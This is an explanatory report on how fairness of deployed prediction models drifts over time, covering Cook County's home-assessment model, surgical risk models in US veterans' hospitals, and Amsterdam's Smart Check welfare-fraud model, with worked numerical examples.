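Suppose an assessor overvalues a cheap home and undervalues an expensive one, then leaves both figures unchanged for three years.

| | Cheaper home | Dearer home |
|---|---|---|
| Price when assessed | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Assessed value | $130,000 | $450,000 |
| Assessment ratio | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Price rise over three years | 80% | 25% |
| Price after three years | $180,000 | $625,000 |
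| Assessment ratio after three years | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The gap in the ratios disappears even though neither assessment changes. If the two owners owe $10,000 of tax between them, the owner of the cheaper home pays $2,241 throughout. A bill based on actual prices would have been $1,667 at first and $2,236 three years later, so the overpayment falls from $574 to $5.

While assessments stay fixed, the change depends only on how fast the two prices grow:

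new gap in log ratios = old gap − difference in log price growth

Here the old gap is ln(1.30/0.90) = 0.368 and the difference in growth is ln(1.80/1.25) = 0.365, so the remaining gap is only 0.003. If the more expensive home had risen in price faster instead, the gap would have widened.

If a perfect valuation model now valued the homes at $180,000 and $625,000, the slope would stay at about zero. An evaluator would find no gain in fairness, even though the same model would have removed the whole gap three years earlier.

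### The same system in three areas

Until 2018, Cook County valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. A new assessor, Fritz Kaegi, took office in December 2018 and replaced this process in stages. From 2021, his office used one countywide model built from gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model also used richer data, such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport. For Chicago's 2021 reassessment, the office trained it on about 504,000 sales from the previous seven years, and analysts reviewed the results before the office mailed them to owners.

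Because the county reassesses a third of its territory each year, the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022, and the southern and western suburbs (the "South") in 2023. For Chicago, Liu analysed 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022 and compared the change in the city's slope with the change in suburbs that did not yet have the system:

effect = (Chicago after − Chicago before) − (suburbs after − suburbs before)

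The subtraction removes any change in slope common to all areas. It gives the right answer only if the slopes would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly had before 2021. Liu also allowed the average ratio in each township to shift every quarter, so that a general rise in prices would not count as a change in slope. By 2023 no area without the system remained, so Liu compared the South with areas that already had it.

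| Reassessment | Slope with old values | Slope with new values | Estimated effect on slope | Average error, previous and new reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.39 | −0.20 | +0.22 | 40.0% and 28.0% |
| North, 2022 | −0.23 | −0.21 | +0.04 | 17.1% and 15.9% |
| South, 2023 | −0.39 | −0.43 | +0.01 | 26.7% and 26.7% |

Both slope columns use the same year's sales, one with the old values and the other with the new. The estimated effects don't equal the difference between the columns because they come from the comparison between areas and adjust for neighbourhood racial composition. With that adjustment, Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, and the reform raised it by an average of 0.216 over the next two years.

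Liu illustrates the size of this effect by comparing a $200,000 home with one that sells for about $543,000. The cheaper home's assessment fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to the other's. That would save its owner about $660 a year in tax if the more expensive home's assessment stayed the same.

Liu argues that the old regressions pulled home values towards the middle because they applied one formula to all the homes in a township. The new model improved accuracy most where that formula fitted worst. Errors fell by 32% in the cheapest third of census tracts and 39% in the most expensive third, but by only 21% in the middle third. Assessments in the northern suburbs were already accurate, so the model had little to correct there.

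Among homes of the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios before the reform. This difference also shrank in Chicago, but the estimate is less certain, and similar changes appeared at several other reassessments.

### Prices in the South moved first

The South's history resembles the invented example. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of its neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The slope had moved from −0.46 to −0.38 by 2020, while the 2017 assessments were still in force. The 2020 reassessment, which used an earlier set of models, improved the slope by only another 0.02.

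If the market had already corrected the problem by 2023, though, the South's slope should have been flatter than Chicago's was before its reform. It was −0.39 in both places. To explain this, Liu separates the differences between neighbourhoods from those among homes in the same neighbourhood:

| Slope | Chicago 2021, old and new values | South 2023, old and new values |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | −0.12 and +0.10 | +0.05 and −0.08 |
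| Within neighbourhoods | −0.70 and −0.55 | −0.74 and −0.73 |

Rising prices had already eliminated regressivity between neighbourhoods in the South, so the new model had none of it left to remove. Regressivity remained within neighbourhoods, where the reform helped in Chicago but not in the South, and Liu does not establish why. The evidence that the market changed fairness while assessments stayed the same is strong, but the claim that this explains most of the South's lack of improvement is therefore less secure.

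The error was 26.7% for new values in both 2020 and 2023. By 2023, however, the frozen 2020 values were about 36% off, so the reassessment brought assessments much closer to current prices. Part of that improvement presumably came from catching up with a general rise in prices, which doesn't affect how homeowners share the tax.

### When the learned trend stopped

House prices can also affect fairness through the model's training data. Suppose the assessor gives the cheaper invented home a new value of $180,000, its current price. The model's prediction stays the same whether the price then rises or falls. If the price rises another 10%, to $198,000, the ratio is 0.91 and the owner pays too little. If it falls 5%, to $171,000, the ratio is 1.05 and the owner pays too much.

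In the South, an index based on repeat sales of the same homes rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022 in the cheapest neighbourhoods. In 2023 it rose by only 4% there, compared with 6% in the most expensive neighbourhoods. The new assessments were highest, relative to prices, in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. A neighbourhood whose prices had grown about 10% a year faster than another's had a ratio of assessment to price about 3.4% higher. But in Chicago in 2021, where prices kept rising faster in the cheaper neighbourhoods, the ratio was lower in the neighbourhoods with the fastest price growth.

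This pattern fits the idea that the model valued neighbourhoods at the level their prices had reached, but it is only a correlation. The northern suburbs had the same 3.4% tilt in 2022, and Liu charts the price trends of cheap and expensive neighbourhoods only for Chicago and the South.

Liu also used the assessor's archived data to build two models with the same inputs, a simple regression and a gradient-boosted model. From 2019 to 2022, the boosted model was slightly more accurate in three of the four years. For values as of January 2023, it was less accurate, with an average error of 26.6% against 25.9%. When the models instead predicted the price on each home's actual sale date, Liu found no clear difference. Neither is the county's production model, so the result is only a possible explanation for the South's disappointing outcome.

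A test on sales up to 2022 would have given little warning of this because the trend was still under way, unless the tester had simulated a sudden stall in the cheapest neighbourhoods. A live pilot in Chicago would have been misleading because the errors there went in the opposite direction.

### Three areas and a bundle of reforms

Although the study includes many thousands of sales, the county introduced the system in only three areas. When Liu treats each township as a separate unit, Chicago's improvement would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.01). Liu prefers a method that treats each of the three areas as one unit, which gives a p-value of 0.03 with the adjustment for neighbourhood racial composition and 0.08 without it. A third test calculates how often Chicago would show the largest effect if the county had picked the first area at random. With three areas, the lowest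 p-value this test can give is one third, which is what Liu found.

The 0.24 difference between the effects in Chicago and the South is also uncertain. Its p-value is below 0.01 if townships count separately, but 0.11 if areas do. Counting townships separately also makes the South's own result more precise, enough to rule out an improvement larger than about a third of Chicago's.

The reform also changed the model, the data, the staff review and the documentation at the same time. Kaegi's office had reassessed the North in 2019 and the South in 2020 without the new system, which gives some indication of what the new administration achieved by other means. The slope improved by about 0.00 in the North and 0.05 in the South, far less than in Chicago.

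One part of the 2021 package adjusted the slope directly. After the model made its predictions, the office divided the homes in each township into five groups by predicted value and shifted each group towards recent sale prices. It dropped this step in later years. Chicago's new assessments in 2024 had an error of 28.7%, only slightly higher than in 2021, and kept roughly two thirds of the improvement in slope since 2018. The step therefore wasn't essential, but it may have contributed to the original gain.

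### How noisy prices imitate unfairness

Even a perfect assessor would appear somewhat regressive by this measure. Two identical homes can sell for different prices because one buyer is eager or one seller is in a hurry. The home that happens to sell for more looks expensive and has a low ratio, while the other looks cheap and has a high ratio. If the assessor knows every true value exactly, the slope is:

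slope = −(variance of luck) / (variance of true values + variance of luck)

The variances are those of log prices. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation of luck is 0.1. In a neighbourhood where true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.20. Across a whole county where true values have a standard deviation of 0.6, the slope is about −0.03. This helps explain why the slopes within neighbourhoods are so steep.

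Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version in *Fair Property Tax*. Even the best possible prediction of log price from the available data has a negative slope unless the data explain prices completely. The size of the slope equals the share of variation in log prices that the data don't explain, so a model whose inputs explain 80% would have a slope of −0.2. Some of this can be real unfairness. For example, if the data don't show that a house needs a new roof, its owner may pay too much.

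McMillen and Singh (2022), in *Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments*, call regression-based measures "seriously flawed" because they tend to show regressivity even when there is none. *A review of vertical equity measures in property assessments* (2023), by the Statistical Tools and Measures Task Force of the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), recommends reporting several tests instead of relying on one.

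This objection weakens conclusions about the size of the slope more than those about its change. If luck contributed the same amount before and after the reform, it cancels out in Liu's comparison of Chicago across the two periods. The reform would then have removed more than half of the real unfairness. For example, if luck accounted for 0.15 of Chicago's original 0.43, the improvement of 0.216 would be about three quarters of the remaining 0.28.

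Random variation in sale prices doesn't seem to explain all the regressivity that remains. Acevedo Villena and colleagues, who worked with the assessor's office, tested the same type of model on sales from 2025. They ranked homes by an average of sale price and predicted value, which reduces the bias from noisy prices. The typical prediction was still 19% above the sale price in the lowest tenth of homes and below it in every other tenth. They developed a training penalty that discourages this pattern, and in their tests it cut one standard measure of regressivity by about a quarter. The office added the penalty as an option to its public code in July 2026, but the tests do not show its effect on actual assessments.

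### What one deployment can hide

In the northern suburbs, whether the system appeared to help depended on which reassessment was evaluated. The 2022 reassessment had no detectable effect on the slope. Over the next three years, with those assessments frozen, the slope worsened from −0.21 to −0.30. The 2025 reassessment brought it back to −0.19, an estimated improvement of 0.105 with a standard error of 0.028. Most of that improvement reversed drift that had built up under the system's own earlier values.

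A broad evaluation of the new administration faces the same difficulty. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) publicises a study by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago, which estimated how much middle- and lower-income owners had saved compared with the previous system. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) reports that the study also found persistent under-assessment. According to Liu, the study did not estimate what would have happened without the reforms. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the market.

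Drift that favours cheap neighbourhoods can also end abruptly. Quig and Nitkin (2025) report in *Brace For Impact* that values doubled for 37,000 homes on the South and West Sides in Chicago's 2024 reassessment. Experts and county officials told them that investors buying in these neighbourhoods were partly responsible. Even accurate increases may cause hardship when several years of price growth affect tax bills at once.

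The values of commercial property also affect those bills. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Assessor Kaegi, South and West Side Community Leaders Urge Legislature* (2025) blames record increases in Black and Latino neighbourhoods on a separate appeals board, which had reduced the values of large commercial buildings. The office has an interest in blaming someone else, but lower values for commercial buildings do shift tax onto homes. Among homeowners, appeals did not undo the effect of the 2021 reform. Liu's estimate was 0.216 both before and after appeals.

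### Should the market trigger an audit?

Most audit rules require audits on a fixed schedule or when the system changes. Liu argues that changes in the housing market should determine when audits happen instead. An assessor could use new sales at any time to compare the ratios of assessed value to sale price for cheap and expensive homes, and start a full audit when they diverge. Liu has not tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule.

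The North's deterioration after 2022 is a good reason to measure between reassessments. The slope could worsen without any change in the model's outputs or the tax rules, so an office that audited only new models would have missed it. But the deterioration developed over three years, so an annual check could have found it, as could a check triggered by market changes. The Cook County evidence therefore supports regular measurement more clearly than it supports a market trigger. A trigger would have a greater advantage where prices can diverge within a few months.

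The trigger should use assessment ratios as well as prices. In the South before 2020, diverging prices were making assessments fairer, but an alarm based on prices alone would have sounded anyway. Such an alarm could still have warned the office that its next model would be trained on data from an unusual boom.

Much of the South's problem in 2023 lay within neighbourhoods, so a comparison between neighbourhoods would have missed it. A single figure for the whole area can also mislead, because the mix of homes sold keeps changing. Between 2020 and 2023, the cheapest neighbourhoods, where assessments had the largest errors, rose from 21% to 28% of sales in the South. As a result, the overall error stayed the same even though the error within every price group fell slightly. An assessor would need to follow the same groups of neighbourhoods over time and check the homes within each group separately.

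Cook County can keep checking its valuations against sales, which provide an outside, though noisy, measure of value. A lender has no such measure for the applicants it rejects. But finding a growing gap doesn't lower anyone's tax bill until the assessor's office revises the assessments. Research that Liu cites found that Philadelphia's move to more frequent reassessments made the tax fairer overall, though not equally in every neighbourhood.

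## Clinical risk models followed over eleven years

A hospital usually learns within weeks whether a prediction about a patient came true. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked three models that predict complications after surgery, using records from US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. Some gaps between patient groups widened and others narrowed. Updates that kept the models accurate on average closed some of these gaps and enlarged others.

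The term *fairness drift* predates this study, although Liu credits the study with it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), two of whom co-wrote this study, defined it in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* as performance that drifts differently in different groups.

### Three models and 1.7 million operations

The records covered 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients. Davis and colleagues used the operations from 2013 to train one model for each of three outcomes within 30 days of surgery: death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia. They tested the models on operations from the next ten years. Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included illnesses, the type of operation and vital signs, but not race or ethnicity. No doctor acted on the predictions, so a feedback loop can't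 explain the drift.

Every quarter, the researchers compared Black patients with White patients and women with men, though women accounted for only 9% of operations. They measured accuracy, sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags), specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it doesn't flag) and calibration error (the average distance between predicted and observed risk).

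| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations followed by the outcome | 1.0% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Predicted risk that counts as high | 3.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Sensitivity in 2013, women minus men | +8.6 points (not significant) | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Accuracy in 2013, women minus men | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
| Recalibrations, 2014–2023 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
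| Accuracy gap by sex, without updates | widened | widened | widened |
| Accuracy gap by sex, with updates | widened less | returned to near its 2013 size | no clear effect |

The models were more accurate for women, but this did not necessarily benefit them. When an outcome is rare, accuracy depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. The readmission and pneumonia models raised fewer false alarms about women but also missed more of the women who went on to have the complication.

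Without updates, all three models became less accurate and less well calibrated. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap between them widened. Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead, so they presumably ended up behind. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close this gap. The readmission model's overall performance drifted the most, but its racial gaps stayed stable, so a drop in average performance doesn't show that one group has fallen behind another.

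The calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. In the pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the model became fairer by this measure without improving for either group.

These trends are exploratory. The researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (0.01). They also suggest that updates reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy drift by sex, but the effect was not significant when they tested it (p ≈ 0.7).

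### One recalibration for two groups

A hospital can respond to drift in three main ways. It can leave the model alone, *recalibrate* it by adjusting its predicted risks while keeping the rest of the model, or *refit* (retrain) it by learning new rules from newer data. A simple recalibration uses two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, while changing b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, the order of patients by predicted risk stays the same.

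Davis and colleagues tested recalibration but not refitting. When calibration worsened across the whole population, an automatic detector raised an alarm and selected a window of recent operations. A statistical test was then used to decide between keeping the model and applying one of three kinds of recalibration, favoring the smallest change that would help. None of these steps accounted for race or sex.

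An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A hospital offers home visits to surgical patients with a predicted readmission risk of at least 8%. The model predicts a 10% risk for 4,500 of the 9,000 male patients and 200 of the 1,000 female patients, and 4% for everyone else. These predictions are correct except for the 200 women, whose true risk is 13%. A new treatment given only to men then cuts the true risk of the 4,500 men to 6%.

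Of the 4,700 patients with a score of 10%, 6.3% now return to hospital (270 men and 26 women). The hospital therefore lowers the score to 6.3%.

| | At first | After the new treatment | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the higher score, men | 0 points | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Error in the higher score, women | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Difference between these errors | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 6.4 points |
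| Accuracy, men | 53.0% | 51.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, women | 79.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy gap | 26.4 points | 28.4 points | 0.8 points |

The recalibration raises accuracy for both sexes and almost eliminates the gap between them, but only because the model has stopped flagging anyone and most patients never return to hospital. The new score fits the men, who make up 96% of the patients with that score, but is further from the women's actual risk. The 200 women still have a 13% risk, well above the hospital's threshold, but they no longer get a visit.

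Something similar, though less extreme, probably happened to the real readmission model. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the original model would have started to flag too many patients. Its sensitivity rose over time. Recalibration restored its accuracy but pushed its sensitivity below the 2013 level. In the pneumonia model, recalibration improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years the calibration gap between them was larger than without updates. Davis and colleagues think this was probably because men had about ten times as many operations as women.

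Recalibrating each group separately would correct the scores in the example to 6% for men and 13% for women. The hospital would then offer visits to the 200 women and to no men. Every decision would follow the hospital's rule, but the sensitivity gap would grow from 15 to 45 percentage points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar conflict in synthetic data on 16 diseases. Recalibrating by group improved calibration but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs, whereas setting a separate threshold for each group reduced it in all 48.

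### When fairness does not carry over

Moving a model to different patients can immediately change its disparities. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 American sites. When they tested it on other patients from those sites, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points.

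The researchers used a causal diagram to look for the reason. They found that the change of location directly affected who the patients were, which conditions patients of the same age and sex had, and what the photographs looked like for patients with the same condition, age and sex. The Colombian patients were older and had more sun-related skin damage and less eczema, and their cases could include more photographs.

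They call this a *compound shift*. Equal error rates are guaranteed to carry over to a new place only if Asiaee and Aryan's condition holds, which is that the model's input data is distributed the same way in both places for patients of the same group with the same outcome. The photographs in Colombia did not meet this condition, so equal performance in the United States did not guarantee equal performance in Colombia.

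In their second case, set in a single Boston hospital, they trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then applied it to patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The model's inputs did not include the reason for admission, which influenced almost everything about these patients.

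An adjustment to equalise error rates across ages cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, where the researchers had fitted it, but widened the gap to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. A hospital that buys a model certified as fair therefore still has to test it on its own patients, and perhaps in each type of ward.

### What researchers have learned about retraining

Schrouff and colleagues suggested that hospitals might need to retrain models on local data. Later studies found that the result of retraining depends on which data the hospital uses. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted dangerous weeks of high blood sugar for 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared leaving the model alone with retraining it on all past data, on a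 random subset of past data, or on the latest period only.

Retraining on all past data or on a random subset gave the best and most stable performance. Retraining on the latest period alone consistently widened the gaps in selection rates and true-positive rates between groups defined by sex, age, or the caregivers' education or income. The random subsets were about the same size as a single period, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the difference. A period contained only about 16 to 30 patients from one dataset, and the latest ones may have been unusual.

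Adding a new kind of data to a model can harm the patients who lack it. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated adding laboratory results to a model that listed the 20% of emergency visits most likely to end in hospital admission. After ordinary retraining on the old inputs, the list included 18.8% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet. After the update, the list included more admitted patients overall but only 4.2% of those without results, and patients with results took most of the places.

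The same thing happened when the researchers trained models on data from a second hospital, where the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Calibration had improved among patients without results, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss without changing the total number of alerts. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, and the availability of results differed by race, so such an update can also affect racial groups unequally.

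### Coding, treatment and case mix

The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* list the usual causes of drift as changes in the population, in how hospitals deliver care, and in how staff measure and record data. Each of these changes can affect one group more than another.

**Recording and coding.** Laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, dropping this adjustment lowers the average estimate for Black veterans from 82.9 to 71.6 and raises the share classified as having chronic kidney disease from 15.5% to 26.3%. A risk model that uses the estimate would suddenly receive different inputs for Black patients whose kidneys had not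 changed.

A treatment given mainly to one group changes that group's outcomes but not necessarily the model's input data about it, as with the home visits. Doctors can cause the same kind of drift by acting on a model's warnings. Flagged patients get better care and do better, so a model retrained on their records may fail to rate similar patients as high risk.

**Case mix** is the range of patients a model scores. In February 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began using its suicide-risk model on a much broader population. Before that, staff needed to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. That number rose to 136 after the change, but it was only 22 among the kinds of patients the model had scored before. If the additional patients had been mostly women, the model would have appeared to get worse for women.

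Drift also affected a model that the veterans' health system uses nationally to rank more than five million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that the share of flagged patients who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. They link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but about two thirds of this drop had already appeared in the 2019 scores, whose outcomes they measured in March 2020. Almost all of the drop can be explained by a lower rate of admission or death among all patients, which fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The system always flags the top tenth of patients, so even if it had kept finding the same proportion of those who were admitted or died, their share of flagged patients would have fallen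 to about 14.4%.

Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. They acknowledge that recalibration may not help a model like this one, because it changes patients' predicted risks but not their ranking, so the same people stay in the top tenth. Their main results describe the whole population and do not show whether the extra false alarms affected one race or sex more than another.

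### Monitoring by group, and who has to act

In the surgical study, a check by group before release would have shown that the readmission and pneumonia models missed more women. The developers could then have chosen different thresholds. No test on data from 2013 could have shown the racial gap that later emerged in the pneumonia model, but quarterly checks would eventually have shown it. In 2023 the racial gap in calibration grew in both the pneumonia and readmission models. The update procedure, which was based only on results for the whole population, had not changed either model since 2020.

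If Ceross and Zhu's comparison of updated and frozen models had been run before each update, with separate results for each group, it would have shown that recalibration improved the pneumonia model more for men. For an update like the one Siddappa and colleagues simulated, the comparison must also separate patients who have the new data from those who don't. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can first test it on its own patients without letting the scores affect care.

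Monitoring also requires choosing which measure matters most. Roy and colleagues argue that for readmission it should be the share of cases missed, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. A hospital following this advice would have worried more about the sensitivity gap than about the accuracy gap that recalibration repaired.

Small groups make all these checks less reliable. Even across the whole veterans' system, women had only about 3,700 operations per quarter, and fewer than 40 of these patients would have died within 30 days. With so few deaths, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Cumulative-sum monitoring, which adds up small deviations over time, can help, but a single hospital may still need to pool its data with other hospitals.

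Small samples can also distort a comparison between two models. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has no gap between two groups and the updated one has a 5-point gap. Audits with 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other would on average show an increase of only about 3 points, because chance alone makes the old model appear to have a 2-point gap.

A hospital that built its own model can recalibrate or retrain it, but the licence for a commercial model may forbid both. Davis and colleagues argued in 2022 that hospitals still have a duty to monitor commercial models. If a hospital finds a growing gap between patient groups, it can report it to the vendor, warn the doctors who use the scores, or switch the model off. Early in the pandemic, a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% and hospital staff temporarily disabled it. Everyone who received the alerts could see that failure,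 but a gap between groups may go unnoticed unless someone is assigned to look for it. Davis and colleagues did not settle how large such a gap must be before a hospital should suspend a model that still helps most of its patients.

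## Amsterdam's welfare model in testing and in a live pilot

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. In early tests, it wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality more often than other applicants. The city corrected the nationality disparity and tried the model on live applications, where it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city could not explain the disparities and stopped the project in November 2023.

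### Choosing whom to investigate

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

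The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so staff can see what produced a high score. Its 15 inputs covered applicants' addresses and housing, previous benefits, income and assets. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

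The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that its label for a justified case, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases also had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

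The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, did not. The developers removed age and some other inputs after the council objected, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate.

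### The first test and the correction

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
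| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of their flags were wrong. The city chose the second row, the *false positive share*, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

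The city also measured its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* the training data, giving some past cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found 40 justified cases among the Western applicants and 60 among the non-Western applicants. Each justified case then counts as 1.25 cases if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not, and these weights are swapped for unjustified cases. Both groups now have the equivalent of 50 justified and 50 unjustified cases, so using the inputs to guess who is Western doesn't help the model predict which cases are justified.

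Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation.

The correction also substantially widened the gap in the last row of the table, between the shares of flags that were mistaken. As in the lender example, no imperfect model could equalise every measure here, but a better one could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked for differences by parenthood, and it made no attempt to correct the difference between men and women.

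Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of another gap in the checks, because equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

### What happened in the pilot

During the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and people it flagged could be investigated. According to Lighthouse, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April as the start.

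Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. Applicants with children were also at a disadvantage.

The two accounts disagree about whether the model worked. The journalists reported that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

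More published evidence supports the journalists' conclusion. They designed their own tests, which city officials ran on the real data, and they published the aggregate results. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures during these tests. The city also had no reliable comparison between the model and caseworkers. The joint article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse's technical account explains that the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two. The employees who checked the flagged applications presumably knew the model had flagged them, so their judgements were not independent of it.

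Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred another 12 months of testing and refinement. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

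### Possible reasons for the reversal

The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversal. The model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were justified, so it was likely to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. In the pilot, false positives became much more common relative to missed cases, which suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of mistaken flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why they fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

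The applicants may have changed, since the test applications were at least a year older than those in the pilot. A group's false positive share depends on π, the share of its members whose applications need investigating:

false positive share = (1 − π) × false-positive rate

The figures in the table imply that π was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the correction gave both groups a false positive share of 15%, their false-positive rates would be 37.5% and 28.3% respectively. If π then fell to 10% in both groups and these rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would rise to 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. A change in π could therefore upset the balance that the city had achieved, but this one would have disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what happened. Some other change in the applicants might have caused the reversal,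 but neither the city nor Lighthouse identifies one in its account.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the pilot's difference by sex. If half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The Z-test used in the advertising experiments would give a value of about 1.7, just short of significance. With more false positives in total, the same 22% would be significant. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole change, from men being 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged to women being 22% more likely, because that change is larger than the pilot's gap alone.

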